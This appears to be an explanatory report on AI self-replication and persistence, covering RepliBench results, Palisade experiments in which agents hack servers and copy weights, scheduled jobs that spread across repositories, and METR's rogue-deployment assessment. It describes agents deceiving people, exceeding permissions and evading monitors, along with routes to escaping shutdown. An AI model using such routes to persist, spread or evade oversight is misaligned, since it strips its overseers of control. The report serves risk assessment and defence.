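AISI's article *RepliBench* explains that the benchmark's tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The tests also measured each ability separately. A model probably needs to pass every task to be able to replicate, and even then it might fail to put the steps together.

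### What later tests found

AISI repeated 11 of the 20 evaluations on models released over several years. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but they still struggled to deploy themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

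AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), which announced the findings that December, also describes the results as coming from controlled tests, not real-world use.

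Palisade Research, a security research group, has since tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), using three Qwen models whose weights anyone can download. Each model broke into a vulnerable server and copied its weights there, along with the software needed to run them as an agent. The copies then did the same to new targets, in a chain of up to three steps.

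The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate across the models Palisade tested rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Those results include Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights. The researchers had them install Qwen's weights instead, so those trials tested whether a model could break in and set up a working agent, but not whether it could obtain and copy its own weights.

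Palisade also built a simulator that projects the measured speeds and success rates onto an unlimited supply of targets. In one projection, a single agent led to 13,000 replicas within 12 hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, because its test machines had weak defences and it told the agents which machines to attack. An hourly schedule would start 12 runs in that time, but there would still be only one schedule.

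### Five cases compared

The next table compares five cases, from an ordinary script to a model that has copied its own weights. The last column shows whether a company that provides the model or the machine can still cut the system off.

| Case | Persistence | Reasoning model | Resources of its own | Spread | Independence from providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain nightly script | Until someone stops the schedule | No | No, the owner pays | No | No, the build service can stop it |
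| Scheduled run that calls a commercial model through a stored key | Until someone stops the schedule | Yes, while the key works | No, the owners of the repository and the key pay | No | No, the build service or the model company can stop it |
| Model-calling run that can also edit its own schedule | Until someone stops it, possibly past its original end date | Yes, while the key works | No, the same owners pay | No | No, the same companies can stop it |
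| Model-calling run that creates schedules in further repositories | Until someone stops every copy | Yes, while the keys work | No, but it may use more owners' accounts | Yes, as far as its credentials reach | No, the same companies can stop it |
| Model running from its own copied weights | Until someone shuts down every machine it uses | Yes | Only if it can obtain machines or money | Only if it can repeat the copying | Yes from the model's developer, but not from whoever hosts the machine |

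A plain script can call a model if someone has stored a key it can use. Editing its own schedule on GitHub would also require a credential that can change workflow files, and creating schedules in other repositories would require one that covers those repositories. People grant each of these permissions for ordinary reasons, so an organisation could give one job all three without anyone deciding to let it spread.

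Running from copied weights requires substantial hardware, not just another permission. The smallest of Palisade's three models has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 GB, which is more memory than a standard two-core runner has. GitHub also limits hosted jobs to six hours. Both constraints make a build service a poor place to run a copied model, although an owner's self-hosted runner could have suitable hardware.

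A program can also spread workflow files without a reasoning model, as Shai-Hulud did with stolen tokens. A model could help a job adapt to unfamiliar repositories, but how many it can reach still depends on the job's credentials.

### Why the mechanism might matter

In 2025, the models AISI tested struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably on new machines. An agent that commits a schedule doesn't have to solve that problem, because the platform provides a working machine and new credentials for each run. A model too weak to maintain its own server could still leave a job that runs for years.

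Even a plain nightly test script keeps running after the session ends, but it can only repeat the same test, even if it runs for years. Persistence matters more when the job can call a model, because the model can respond to what it finds in each run.

Such a job also gets more chances at a difficult task. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of completing a task in one run, as in the calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it tries once a night and the attempts are independent, it has about a 52% chance of succeeding within ten nights and about an 89% chance within thirty. The gain would probably be smaller, because a model often fails for the same reason each time. Every failed run also leaves a record that the owner can find.

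Raizada and colleagues found that models' difficulty in retaining context was an obstacle to persistent self-replication. Scheduled runs face the same obstacle, since each starts on a new machine without any context from the previous run. But the repository can hold notes from one run to the next, and agents can use what other agents have left. In AISI's cyber tests, which allowed internet access and had some safety filters switched off, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

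An agent may also be able to spread without copying any model weights. Some writers on AI safety call such agents personality self-replicators. An agent built on OpenClaw, for example, gets its character from a few text files containing its instructions, persona and memories. The rest is free software and a commercial model it can call over the internet. If the agent copies those files to another machine and starts the software there, the second agent will have the same instructions and memories and can use the same model.

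The text files might take up tens of kilobytes, while the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up a terabyte at two bytes each. The agent also doesn't need to break into the company that developed the model, because the company runs the model for it as long as someone pays for its calls.

A repository can hold the same kinds of text file, along with a workflow that starts an agent at set times. If a scheduled run adds those files and the workflow to a second repository, and that repository has a key for a model, there are two agents with the same instructions. The table includes this case as a job that creates schedules in further repositories. Such a job wouldn't meet the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, because the weights stay with the model company. But an owner would still face a system that makes working copies of itself, so a definition based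 on weights is too narrow for deciding whether a job is dangerous.

Agents that can edit their own text files could also change as they spread. If a change made an agent more likely to copy itself, that version would become more common, even if nobody intended it. This would require many copies and enough time for the differences to matter. There appears to be no documented case of a committed schedule spreading this way, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely or never scheduled work without explicit instructions.

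### Why it might matter little

The opposing argument is that a leftover schedule runs on accounts that someone else controls. The owner can read the schedule file, the build service can refuse to run it, and the model company can revoke the key it uses. An agent that has copied itself to a hidden server has none of these weaknesses.

This argument is convincing for the plain script. The upload test may go unnoticed for years, but that is a maintenance problem, because the script does nothing to stop its owner from finding and deleting it.

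It is also convincing for a job that calls a model through a stored key, although revoking the key doesn't remove the schedule. The job still starts every hour, and if someone later stores a new key under the same name, it can call the model again. Companies routinely replace keys for security, which could revive a job everyone thought had ended. The owner therefore has to remove the schedule as well as the key.

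A job that can edit its own schedule is harder to limit in advance, because it could postpone an end date in its workflow file. The change would appear in the repository's history, and the owner could still delete the file. A lease stored outside the repository would prevent the job from extending its run this way.

The argument is weakest for a job that creates schedules in other repositories. Suppose its credential covers 40 repositories belonging to several teams. If every copy creates one more each day, the copies double daily and reach all 40 repositories on the sixth day. A team that then deletes the workflow from its repository leaves 39 copies running, and one of them might put the file back. Palisade's researchers describe a similar difficulty with a spreading agent, where people have to disable every copy.

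An organisation can still stop this job more easily than it could stop an agent on hidden servers. Once it revokes the credential, the job can't spread further, and the owners can delete the existing schedules. If the copies share a model key, revoking that key cuts them all off from the model at once. Their combined cost also makes them easier to notice. A company might overlook $12 a day in model calls, the cost of the hourly job in earlier examples, for months. At that rate, 40 copies would cost $480 a day, which the company would probably notice.

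A model running from its own copied weights needs neither a workflow file nor a model company, so finding a file or revoking a key won't stop it. Someone can still switch off the machine if they can find it and have the authority to do so. In one Palisade test, an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers considered this spread across countries a serious legal obstacle to shutting it down.

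Both arguments are therefore right, but about different jobs. A leftover script or model-calling job matters mainly because of its cost and its access to credentials, and its owner can end it with a few changes. Once a job can create copies in other people's repositories, no single repository owner can end it, and it deserves the caution people apply to replication. The difference in practice is which credentials the job has, so an owner can keep it from copying itself this way by denying it write access to other repositories.

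### What METR concluded about rogue deployments

METR has examined a related danger inside AI companies, which it calls a rogue deployment, where a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term also covers agents that stay on the company's own machines without copying their weights to an outside server.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. For the assessment, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents.

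According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that lack of robustness means the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

When assessing means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent barely needs these skills to create a schedule, but it would need all three to keep the schedule running while its owner tried to remove it.

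The study found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. If an agent leaves an unwanted schedule behind, this evidence suggests it was more likely trying to finish its task than planning to survive. The findings also give operators reason to distrust an agent's own account of its work.

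METR's evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

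The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw from the study without public notice before approving the release of their information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but outsiders can't check all the evidence behind them.

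METR's assessment ended on 16 March 2026, four months before agents broke into Hugging Face. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after the assessment and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. Its finding that agents couldn't withstand a determined shutdown may not hold for newer models.

A leftover job that starts an agent every hour could fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment if nobody knew about it. If a colleague merged the workflow without reading it, the job arguably had permission but not anyone's informed agreement. The plain upload test doesn't fit, because it runs no agent. A job's age is poor evidence of what the agent can do, because a schedule that has run for three years only because nobody looked for it has never been through the investigation or shutdown effort that METR used as its test.
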